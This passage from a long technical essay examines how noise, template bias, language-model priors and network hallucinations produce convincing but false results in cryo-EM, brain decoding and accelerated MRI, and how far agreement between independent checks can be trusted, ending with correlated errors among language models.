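The program has not altered any pixel's value, yet the average now has one bright pixel and two equally dark ones, like the template. For many images of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the aligned average approaches about (0.85, −0.42, −0.42). If the program had chosen the shifts at random, the average would approach (0, 0, 0). When the template is a photograph of Einstein, the program shifts each noise image to the position where it happens to look most like him, and these chance likenesses add up while the rest of the noise cancels.

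Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out what the average becomes. If x is the template, nᵢ is the i-th of M noise images, and T_ℓ shifts an image by ℓ pixels, the procedure is:

Rᵢ = the shift ℓ that maximises ⟨nᵢ, T_ℓ x⟩

average = (1/M) Σ T₋Rᵢ nᵢ

The first line finds the shift that best matches each noise image to the template, and the second undoes those shifts and averages the images. Like the EHT's astronomers, they treat an image as a sum of striped patterns. They proved that the phases of these patterns in the average converge to those in the template, with a squared error proportional to 1/M, so ten times as many noise images make this error ten times smaller. Phases largely determine where edges and outlines fall, which explains why the face is recognisable. The strengths of the patterns need not match, so the average is usually an imperfect copy.

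They proved that the average becomes a scaled copy of the template when the images are very large and the template's strength is spread widely enough over the patterns. The scale is σ√(2 ln d), where σ is the noise level and d is the number of pixels, which is also the number of possible shifts. More shifts give the program more chances to find a good accidental match, but the scale grows slowly. Going from a thousand shifts to a million raises it from about 3.7σ to 5.3σ.

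These results assume simple random noise, but Balanov and colleagues also proved that the average remains positively correlated with the template for much more general noise. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, found a similar bias in a model closer to cryo-EM, in which objects rotate and the observer sees only a projection. In their model, a weak real signal does little to correct the bias. If the template is complex enough, the signal's effect on the average is roughly proportional to the square of its strength.

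### Comparing two halves of the data

The usual safeguard is to divide the particle images into two sets, build a three-dimensional map from each without using the other, and compare the maps. Random errors should differ between the halves, while real features should appear in both. Microscopists measure the agreement with the Fourier shell correlation (FSC):

FSC(s) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

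F₁ and F₂ are the two maps split into wave patterns, and the asterisk means the same as in LIGO's formula. Each sum covers all the patterns of one fineness s, which form a mathematical spherical shell. Suppose a shell has only two patterns, with values (3, 4) in the first map. If the second map has (4, 3), the FSC is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. If it has (4, −3), the FSC is 0. A map's resolution is the finest detail at which the FSC stays above a chosen threshold, often 0.5 or 0.143.

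Splitting the data does not help if both halves inherit the same bias. Two sets of noise images aligned to the three-pixel template would both average to about (0.85, −0.42, −0.42), so the halves would agree almost perfectly about a bright pixel that does not exist. Adding more images would improve the agreement. In *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, Heymann (2015) describes the "gold standard" as starting each half from a very blurred reference to avoid this problem. The reference can then impose a rough shape on both maps, but any fine detail they share should come from the data.

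The bias can also enter earlier, when a program picks out the patches of a photograph that seem to contain a molecule. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) tested this on simulated photographs containing only noise. They split the photographs into two independent halves, picked 100,000 patches from each, and built a map from each set of patches, using random starting points. The FSC between the two maps was close to zero when they picked patches at random but high when they picked patches that matched a template, even though the halves shared no data and the map-making used no template.

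Topaz, a widely used neural network for picking particles, also produced maps that agreed, though less strongly than those from template matching. It had no template for this test, so the bias came from its training and design. The researchers accepted any patch that Topaz rated at least 25% likely to be a particle, whereas the default is 50%. They note that users often lower the threshold for faint data, but the stricter setting might have produced less bias.

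They then hid a real protein, beta-galactosidase, in heavy noise and retrained Topaz on either that protein or an unrelated ribosome. After training on the ribosome, the map showed ribosome-like features, and its correlation with the true structure was 0.08, compared with 0.24 after training on the correct protein. Even the correct training gave a poor map, so these were difficult data. A ribosome is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a template only slightly different from the real molecule would leave errors that are much harder to notice.

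Another check replaces the fine detail in the particle images with noise and repeats the processing. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, use the result to correct the original FSC:

corrected FSC = (original FSC − noise FSC) / (1 − noise FSC)

If the original FSC is 0.6 but the noise-substituted version still reaches 0.5, the corrected value is only 0.2. This correction measures false agreement that arises after the substitution. If researchers substitute the noise after picking particles, the correction would miss a bias from picking, because the substitution removes the biased detail from the comparison images but not from the originals. Picking from photographs of empty ice is a better null test for that step.

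### The disputed HIV structure

HIV enters cells with a spike made of three copies of a protein pair, gp120 and gp41. Antibodies that neutralise the virus target only this spike, so its structure matters to vaccine designers. In 2012 Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure, at a resolution of about 11 Å, of the spike's uncleaved form, before an enzyme cuts each protein chain into gp120 and gp41. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* describes the spike as a cage around an empty space. In 2013 the group published a more detailed map, at about 6 Å.

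Critics doubted that the photographs contained the protein at all. Richard Henderson explained how picking particles with a template can produce a plausible map from noise, and Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect with random images. Sriram Subramaniam, who was working on the same spike, also published a criticism.

The group replied that its method removed such bias. *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs* (Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski, 2013) describes a procedure that picks particles by matching a template, then realigns them from a neutral starting image using a different criterion, maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood weights every possible alignment by its probability rather than relying on a single best match.

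They tested the procedure on 4,485 patches picked from simulated noise with a template of the HIV spike. The plain average of these patches closely resembled the spike, as the critics would have predicted. But the resemblance was gone after more than 3,000 rounds of realignment, even when they used that average as the starting image. They got the same result from 4,591 patches picked from photographs of real ice with no protein in it. In a planted-signal test, they hid an influenza protein in noise and picked it out with the HIV template. The realigned images showed the influenza protein, even when the signal was only 0.002 times as strong as the noise.

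These were sensible tests of the procedure, but they could not show whether the photographs behind the published structure contained any HIV protein. The null tests were also small. Balanov and colleagues picked 200,000 patches from noise, about 45 times as many as in those tests, and the template reappeared in the averages even though the later processing started without it. They also used different software and sorted the patches into 20 groups instead of one, so the number of patches may not be the only reason for the different result. The published HIV data included 124,478 particle images, much closer to the number of patches in the larger test.

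Mao's group released its data, so outsiders could test the images. Heymann aligned them to the published map, aligned pure noise to the same map, and compared the resolution from equal numbers of each. The noise gave a baseline, much as time-shifted data do in gravitational wave searches. Images of real particles should give better resolution than noise, and images of a limpet protein and a virus clearly did. The HIV images did so only in sets of fewer than 100, and he thought this might be because the simulated noise differed from the noise in real photographs.

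Two other results support the same conclusion. The HIV images did about equally well with the published map and with its negative, in which dense and empty regions are swapped. Heymann also repeated the alignment using only details coarser than 20 Å. If the images had contained real information down to 6 Å, the new map should have recovered finer details not used in the alignment, but it reached only 18 Å. When he used all the detail for alignment, both the HIV images and the noise produced FSC curves consistent with the claimed 6 Å.

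Heymann's result is strong evidence that the images could not support the map, because he used the group's own selected images and gave his program the group's map to look for. Better software could conceivably have found a signal that his missed, and his result does not show what the spike really looks like.

In October 2013 Alberto Bartesaghi, Subramaniam and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure at about 6 Å. According to the abstract on Proteopedia, it had three gp41 helices at its core, which differs sharply from a cage with an empty centre. Subramaniam was hardly neutral, but NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer* reports that other researchers also solved the structure in 2013, by cryo-EM and, separately, by X-ray crystallography. Crystallography provided a physical check because it does not involve picking faint particles from photographs. Some of the difference in shape could be real,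 since the crystal structure was of a cleaved, soluble version of the spike and Mao's group had studied an uncleaved one. The comparison with noise is therefore more direct evidence against the 2012 and 2013 maps.

### Text decoded from random numbers

Electroencephalography (EEG) records weak electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have trained programs to take EEG recordings of people reading and produce the sentences they read. These programs usually pass the recording to a language model trained on large amounts of text, so they have a very strong prior about which words follow which.

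Many of the published scores depended on teacher forcing, in which the program receives the correct earlier words while it predicts the next one. If the sentence is "The film was far too long" and the program predicts "book" as the second word, the tester replaces it with "film" before the program predicts the third. When it reaches the last word, the program has "The film was far too" and can predict "long" without any brain data. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train language models, but someone using a brain decoder would not have the correct words to give it.

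In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo and colleagues (2024) tested how much EEG-to-text programs learn from the EEG. They trained and tested the programs on either EEG or random noise, in all four combinations, and scored each with and without teacher forcing. Programs that received noise could score about as well as programs that received EEG. A program trained and tested on noise has no information about what anyone read, so its score shows what the language model and the training sentences can achieve alone. If a program given EEG only matches that score, the result is no evidence of decoding.

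The result means that nobody can interpret a score based on overlapping words without the noise baseline. It does not prove that EEG contains no information about words, because such scores are crude and correct guesses at common words could hide a small real effect.

Teacher forcing would be a fair way to measure how well a program identifies each word if a program given noise had the same help and did clearly worse. DeWave's developers used it for this purpose because a single early mistake can otherwise cause errors in the rest of a sentence. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several leading systems still have to rely on teacher forcing because their output without it contains too little useful information to assess.

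Fluent output can also hide a complete failure. *NeuSpeech* (2024) gives examples from a program that decodes recordings of the brain's magnetic field while people listen to Dutch sentences. Some are perfect, including an odd sentence about a salad spoiled by a rotten tomato. In another, the person heard about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina, and the program returned a grammatical sentence about pupils walking to school playing purple drums. One would expect this mixture of exact matches and unrelated but well-formed sentences from a program that chooses among sentences it has memorised. Keeping every test sentence out of the training data, including recordings of other people hearing it, would show whether the program can decode sentences it hasn't memorised.

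A decoder can pass this kind of test. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to decode stories that people were hearing. A language model proposed possible wordings, a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause, and the program kept the wordings whose predictions best fitted the scan. The decoded text was closer to the real story than text the same language model produced without brain data. Since both texts shared a prior, the recordings must have supplied the difference. The decoded text captured the gist much better than the exact words.

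### Realistic pictures from brain scans

Programs that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at first convert the scan into numbers describing the picture's content, then pass these to an image generator trained on a huge collection of photographs. The output looks like a photograph even if the numbers are wrong.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined methods that describe pictures partly through features learned from text. The methods had produced impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a scanner. But the methods produced poor reconstructions on a second dataset, in which the test pictures came from different categories of object than the training pictures and included simple artificial shapes. The second dataset is much smaller,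 which could have put the methods at a disadvantage, but an older method from the same laboratory reconstructed that dataset's pictures better.

They traced much of the problem to the first dataset. Its pictures fall into clusters of similar scenes, and the same clusters appear in the training and test sets. A program could therefore do well by recognising the kind of scene and letting the generator produce a typical example. A program trained only on beaches and kitchens might learn to output only beaches, kitchens and mixtures of the two, so a scan of someone looking at a horse would produce a convincing picture of something else. The researchers call this narrowing "output dimension collapse", and found in simulations that more varied training data reduced it.

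The usual scoring method, pairwise identification, can miss this failure. It counts a reconstruction as correct if it resembles the picture the person saw more than it resembles another picture from the test set. Suppose the test pictures fall into ten equally common kinds of scene, and a program recognises only the kind. It will be right in the 90% of comparisons where the other picture is of a different kind, and by chance in half of the rest. It will therefore score 95%, although it recovers nothing that distinguishes pictures of the same kind, such as two beaches.

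Unlike text generated from random numbers, these pictures contain information from the brain, because the program needs it to identify the scene. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) gives further evidence. It compared EEG, magnetic recordings and functional MRI at two field strengths, and found that decoding kept improving as researchers added more data from each person, with no sign of levelling off. Adding more people helped little. It would probably have helped more if the programs were only learning what photographs usually look like, since recordings from new people who saw new pictures could teach them that too.

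Researchers could separately measure how much of a particular picture came from the brain by giving the program a scan of the same person looking at a different beach. Whatever stays the same in the output cannot be evidence of what was on the first beach.

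## MRI reconstructions that look right to radiologists

Programs that turn brain activity into photographs work from very little information about what a person saw. Hospitals use a related method, with much better data, to shorten magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The scanner takes only some of the usual measurements, a trained network fills in the rest, and a radiologist uses the picture to decide whether a patient has a condition such as a tumour or a torn tendon.

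### Fewer measurements

Like the Event Horizon Telescope, an MRI scanner measures an image as a sum of striped patterns. It measures them line by line, and the hardware limits the speed of each line, so a faster scan usually has to skip some. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner measures a quarter of the lines. Several receiver coils, each most sensitive to a different part of the body, can partly make up for the missing lines. An older method, compressed sensing, fills the remaining gaps by assuming that a realistic image has a simple mathematical description. A neural network instead learns from complete scans what usually belongs in the gaps.

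Neither approach can recover everything. Let A stand for the measurement, x for the patient's true image and z for a pattern in the null space, which the scanner cannot register. Then Az = 0, and:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az = Ax

If the scan data don't capture the difference between a healthy brain and one with a small lesion, both images fit the data equally well, so the network's training determines which one the radiologist sees. At moderate scan speeds, most lesions affect the data, but the effect of a small, faint one may be weaker than the noise.

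### The fastMRI challenge of 2020

Developers usually test a network by taking a complete scan, discarding most of the measurements, reconstructing the image from the rest and comparing the result with the complete scan. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest based on this test. The organisers released 6,405 brain scans for developing networks and withheld the complete data from 894 others.

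The contest had three tracks. Two used data from Siemens scanners, like the training data, at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. The third used data from GE and Philips scanners at fourfold acceleration. Eight groups submitted 19 entries, and the organisers chose three finalists in each track by structural similarity (SSIM). This score compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

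Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track, with the complete scan as a reference and without knowing which team had made each image. In 2020 they ranked how well each image showed the patient's disease. The previous year's judges had ranked overall image quality, according to *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020). AIRS Medical, a South Korean company, won all three tracks.

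| Track | Winner's SSIM | Winner's average rank (1 is best) | Agreement between radiologists (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.964 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Eightfold | 0.952 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Fourfold, other makers' scanners | 0.940 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists sometimes saw little difference between the finalists. In the other two tracks, several of them said that none of the images would be acceptable, although the winning SSIM was only slightly lower than at fourfold.

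Some of the images also showed structures that the patient did not have. One fourfold entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold entry had a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and an entry in the third track had a false groove or vessel. In other cases, a network had turned an abnormality into something that looked like normal anatomy. These images had high SSIM scores. The judges could compare them with the complete scan, which a radiologist reading a fast scan in a hospital would not have.

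The test also differs from a real fast scan because the scanner had collected all the data at normal speed. The signal from tissue fades during a measurement, and skipping lines can change how much it has faded by the time the scanner records each remaining line. Muckley and colleagues therefore recommend confirming the results on real fast scans before using the methods on patients.

### How a lesion disappears into an average

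If a network erases a lesion 10 pixels across from a 320 by 320 pixel image, and the SSIM windows are 7 pixels wide, 256 of roughly 102,400 windows overlap the lesion. Even if all 256 scored 0 instead of 1, the average SSIM would fall by only 0.0025, which is less than the 0.004 gap between the winner and the runner-up in the fourfold track. One team lost about 0.3 because its images showed the air around the head as almost perfectly black, while the reference images had faint noise there.

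SSIM is still useful for comparing methods. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave the best rank to the finalist with the highest SSIM. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) measured errors around real abnormalities in 22 knee images and found that methods with higher overall scores also reproduced these small areas better. A high average score can therefore help a hospital choose a network, but it is weak evidence that one patient's scan still shows a particular lesion. In one image from the 2019 contest, none of the networks, including the best-scoring one, reproduced a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Such a tear may require surgery.

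### The dispute over stability

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, ran perturbation tests on six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. For several of them, a computer searched for a tiny change r to the image x that would alter the network's output f as much as possible:

make ‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖ large while keeping ‖r‖ small

Changes almost too faint to see caused severe distortions in the reconstructed images. The worst distortions were so obvious that a doctor would reject the image, but weaker changes produced errors that could pass for anatomy. The same changes hardly affected compressed sensing reconstructions.

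The researchers also added playing-card symbols and lettering to the images to test whether small details would survive. One MRI network that was highly sensitive to tiny changes reproduced these details well, while a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost them all. Finally, they gave five of the networks more measurements than they had been trained to use. Three produced worse images, one stayed about the same, and one improved, so passing one of these tests did not guarantee passing another.

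Gottschling, Antun and colleagues explained the sensitivity mathematically. Suppose two images differ by 10 units, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both correctly must turn a 0.01 change in the measurements into a 10-unit change in the image, so a little noise could make it produce the wrong one. A network can outperform older methods by recovering such details, but doing so makes it less stable. Ordinary noise can cause an error. An MRI network added a false dark area when the group tested it with the worst of 100 random noise patterns, with the worst of 20, and with a single random pattern.

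Others objected that Antun's team had searched only for input changes that damaged the networks' results, then tried those same changes on the older methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and searched separately for the worst changes for the networks and for an older method that favours images with few edges. In every setting, they found networks that were at least as robust as the older method. They also found that training on noise-free data could make a network unstable, and that adding random noise to the training data effectively fixed this.

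Darestani and colleagues ran separate searches for disruptive changes to ten knee images. Changes designed to disrupt compressed sensing damaged its output considerably but had little effect on a neural network, the reverse of what Antun's team had found. When Darestani's team moved from one collection of knee scans to another, or from knees to brains, learned and older methods lost similar amounts of accuracy.

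These replies are convincing evidence that networks are not uniquely fragile, but they do not show that either kind of method is safe. A search may fail to find the worst change, and both groups mostly measured average error, which can be low even when a lesion is missing from the image. Iagaru and colleagues later proved that any method whose outputs are realistic, fit the data and barely vary for a given input must produce some small false details. Here, "small" is relative to how much the realistic images that fit the data differ from one another. How often such details matter to patients is a clinical question.

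### Patients scanned both ways

One way to test a faster MRI method is to scan each patient twice, once normally and once with the faster method. Ideally, the radiologists do not know which images are which, and the researchers check the diagnoses by some means other than MRI, but few studies do both.

In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists who did not know how the images were made rated 113 image pairs from 26 patients. The fast images came from Deep Resolve, a commercial Siemens product, and the study found that they preserved image quality. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two blinded readers assessed eye socket scans from 25 patients. The network's images had sharper edges, but the more experienced reader preferred the conventional ones for detail inside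 tissues.

Such ratings measure how an image looks and how confident the reader feels. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, average diagnostic confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.6 with the network's images, but higher confidence is an improvement only if the diagnoses were at least as accurate.

A study quoted by Iagaru and colleagues compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones that used Deep Resolve Boost, from the same product line. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. The 84.8% figure covers new artefacts in general, so it is not the rate of invented lesions.

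Other studies measured diagnostic accuracy. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, 88 patients had a standard scan, a twofold accelerated scan and a fourfold accelerated scan, and four radiologists read them independently. The radiologists found 98–100% of rotator cuff tears at twofold acceleration and 95–98% at fourfold (sensitivity). They correctly cleared 99–100% of shoulders without a tear at both speeds (specificity).

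*Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* measured how well eight radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.86 without acceleration, 0.82 at threefold acceleration and 0.80 at sixfold. The differences were not statistically significant, but the results were compatible with a loss of up to 0.12 at sixfold, so they do not show that the accelerated images were as good. The radiologists also agreed with one another less at sixfold acceleration.

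*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* reports that doctors preferred the network's images for scans taken after brain tumour surgery. Those images occasionally changed a reader's view of whether any tumour remained, but the doctors' preference does not show which view was correct.

Marka, Meurer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI*, compared MRI readings with what a surgeon later saw inside each joint with a camera. They scanned 32 patients twice, once conventionally and once using the network. Both scans took about the same time, because the network was used to obtain finer detail rather than a shorter scan. Four readers, including the surgeon, interpreted the two sets of images four weeks apart without knowing the surgical findings. With the network's images, they found 42% of the areas of damaged cartilage, up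 from 37% with the conventional images, but correctly identified 79% of the healthy areas as healthy, down from 81%.

The results were worse for the weight-bearing part of the head of the thighbone. Judging from the reported percentages, five patients had damage there, so the four readers had 20 chances to find damage and 108 chances to raise a false alarm. With the network's images, they found damage 13 times instead of 12 and raised 68 false alarms instead of 57. The network may have drawn false irregularities, or readers may have made too much of real ones because the images were sharper.

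Small studies cannot rule out rare failures. If researchers see no hallucinations in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), so a perfect result in 32 patients is compatible with a rate of about 9%. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest et al., 2025) looked for studies of 14 products and found 21 articles, which covered only ten of them. No article evaluated a product prospectively in more than 100 patients, and none analysed hallucinations. *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reviewed 93 studies supplied by manufacturers. Of these, 94% assessed how the images looked, but only 29% clearly tested whether small lesions were visible.

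### What a radiologist can see

Radiologists can often recognise blur, banding and shapes that do not occur in the body. Haller et al. suggest that radiologists can also compare neighbouring slices and other types of image, since a real structure should usually appear in more than one. This comparison exposed the false marks in the temporal lobes, but it is less reliable if the same network processed all the images and made similar mistakes in each.

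A missing lesion is harder to notice, because healthy-looking tissue gives a radiologist no reason to look again. Haller et al. describe a patient whose tiny brain metastases, already known from an earlier scan, seemed to disappear on a follow-up scan that used commercial AI software, then reappeared on the next standard scan. They also cite a study of 33 patients in which five of 94 metastases were missed on the accelerated images, with small, faint ones most at risk. The scanning protocol was unusual, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. A missed metastasis is more likely to change a patient's treatment if it is the only one.

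Radiologists, like the papyrologists who read the scrolls, judge an image partly by whether it makes sense. This judgement does little to help them notice when a network has replaced an abnormality with normal anatomy, because an image of a healthy brain also makes sense.

Haller et al. think hallucinations are probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration typical of commercial products. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that few studies have examined the problem, and one author has a financial interest in a company that sells such software. Hospitals cannot easily check for themselves, because the fast scan usually replaces the ordinary one. They could still give both scans to a random sample of patients and have different radiologists mark the lesions on each, without telling the radiologists which type of scan they were reading. Where the readings disagreed, a further scan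 or a biopsy could often show which was right.

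## How much agreement between checks proves

If two radiologists disagree about a scan, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may still have made the same mistake. Much of the evidence for the scroll readings, the 2015 gravitational wave and the M87 ring comes from agreement between people, programs or instruments. That agreement is more convincing when the checks would rarely all be wrong together.

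### The argument from coincidence

A chain of reasoning becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each step has a 3% chance of error, a ten-step argument has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Separate arguments for the same conclusion have the opposite effect, as the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, pointed out. He calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. If each of m methods has a probability p of failing, and the failures are independent, then:

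P(all fail) = pᵐ

Two methods that each fail 3% of the time would both fail only 0.09% of the time.

Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes form images by quite different physical processes, but both show the same pattern of small dense bodies in blood platelets. Ian Hacking thought in 1983 that it would be an absurd coincidence if both processes produced this pattern by mistake. Some philosophers think such agreement also offers a way out of Collins's circle, in which physicists need a working detector to learn what a working detector should find.

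Agreement between checks is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but two faulty measurements of a number could give almost any values, so they are unlikely to match by chance. Scientists came to accept that molecules exist partly because methods as different as watching particles jiggle in water and measuring electrochemical reactions gave consistent values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

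In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) accepts that such cases are convincing but doubts that they are typical. It is hard to know whether two methods are independent, partly because scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one. Methods can also agree on a false result. For example, several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope showed a structure called the mesosome, which biologists now consider an artefact of the preparation. Other philosophers dispute what this case proves about robustness.

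Wimsatt had already warned of "illusory robustness", using an example from evolutionary biology. Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it helps whole groups survive or reproduce. Biologists with different views on it had built twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that it rarely mattered. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals. He later found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Wade's experiment revealed a problem that adding another model with the same assumptions would not have revealed, although it could not show how common group selection is in nature.

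Stegenga's main objection is that different kinds of evidence usually conflict, and he calls robustness "worse than useless" when they do. When he wrote, most doctors believed that influenza spread only by close contact, because outbreaks did not scatter over long distances and hospital staff rarely caught it any other way. But mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it could travel through the air. Health officials had to decide whether hospital staff needed expensive filtering masks, but had no agreed method for weighing one kind of evidence against another.

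He is right that no formula settles these disputes, but his conclusion is too harsh. When methods conflict, people at least know that something is wrong, and Wimsatt's procedure includes working out why methods disagree. Agreement on an undetected mistake is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to keep looking.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose several methods answer the same yes-or-no question. In 2% of cases, a shared flaw fools all of them. In the other 98%, each has a separate 3% chance of error. If s is the rate of the shared flaw and e is the rate of separate errors, the probability that all m methods are wrong is:

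P(all wrong) = s + (1 − s)eᵐ

Suppose a shared flaw makes every method wrong in 2% of cases, and in the remaining cases each method is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that one method is wrong is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.94%. The probability that two methods are both wrong is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03², or 2.09%. Someone who knew only that each method was wrong 4.94% of the time, and assumed independence, would calculate 0.0494², or about 0.24%.

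| Number of methods | All wrong, with the shared flaw | All wrong, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 2 | 2.09% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 2.003% | 0.012% |
| 10 | 2.000% | About 1 in 12 trillion |

The second method helps, but the next eight add almost nothing. A different kind of measurement, which the flaw does not affect, helps far more even if it is not very accurate. If one that is wrong 20% of the time is added to the first two methods, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.42%, compared with 2% if the third method is of the original kind.

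Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for two methods, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example, ρ is 0.39. The first term, the value under independence, contributes 0.24 percentage points, and the correlation contributes the other 1.84.

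Agreement is even weaker evidence when most candidates are false. Suppose a scroll has 10,000 suspicious marks, only 100 of them are ink, and the percentages in the table are the chances of mistaking a bare mark for ink. Two methods would both accept about 207 of the 9,900 bare marks. Even if they also found all the real ink, two-thirds of the marks they both accepted would be false. With independent errors, about a fifth would be false.

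### What checks can share

When the true answer is hidden, researchers usually can't measure how often a shared flaw occurs, but they can list what the checks have in common and look for a check that differs.

| What the checks share | How it can mislead | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A fault in one scan affects every reading of it | A new scan on a different machine |
| Preprocessing | One template picks the particles for both halves of a cryo-EM dataset | Picking particles without that template |
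| Training labels | Several networks learn the same wrongly traced stroke | A network trained on separately obtained labels |
| Expectations | Readers who know a scroll's title find words that suit it | A reader who knows neither the title nor earlier readings |
| Incentives | A prize for legible text rewards every team for sharper strokes | A reviewer whose pay does not depend on finding text |

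The separate imaging teams for M87, for example, still shared their raw data and a theory that predicted a ring.

### Experts who know what to expect

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues published an experiment on five fingerprint experts. Each expert was given a pair of prints that they had declared a match in one of their own cases about five years earlier. They were led to believe that the pair came from a notorious FBI error, in which investigators had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

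Five experts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the study had no comparison group who looked again without the misleading story. Dror and David Charlton addressed this in a second study that year, where six experts each re-examined eight pairs. They changed six of their 48 decisions, two of them without any misleading information. This suggests that experts are somewhat inconsistent even without misleading context, and its extra effect was too small to measure well with so few people.

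Larger studies have had mixed results. In 2009 Glenn Langenburg and colleagues tested about 40 fingerprint experts and found that misleading context made them more cautious, so they gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than the control group. A 2019 review by Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko covered 29 studies from several branches of forensic science. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced analysts in nine of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing an earlier examiner's decision influenced them in all four studies that tested that. The last result matters most for agreement, because a second expert who knows the first one's answer is not a fully independent check.

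Some forensic scientists recommend revealing context in stages. An examiner records the features of the crime scene mark before seeing the suspect's print, then receives other relevant information later, noting any change of mind and the reason for it. Papyrologists could do the same by transcribing individual letters before they learn a scroll's title or see anyone else's reading. They could still use the title afterwards, but others could see which letters they had read differently because of it.

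Physicists tend to search for mistakes when a result is surprising and stop when it looks right, so even valid corrections can push the answer towards what they expected. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result until they have settled every step of the analysis. Suppose the actual result is 12.5 and theory predicts 12. If a computer adds a secret 7.3, the analysts see 19.8 and cannot tell whether the result agrees with the theory. Once they have settled their methods, they subtract the 7.3 and publish the result, whatever it is.

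The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of electrons, wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, which the researchers learned only after completing their first analysis in 2021. This kept them from steering the result towards a familiar value, but it could not have corrected a fault in the magnet that affected all the data. Hiding the result is also harder with a scroll, because researchers have to see a word to read it.

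### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers often have several language models check an answer and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. Multiple-choice tests, unlike the scroll readings, have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how often models get the same questions wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on another 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so even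 models that made their errors independently would agree more often than random choice predicts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form it is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

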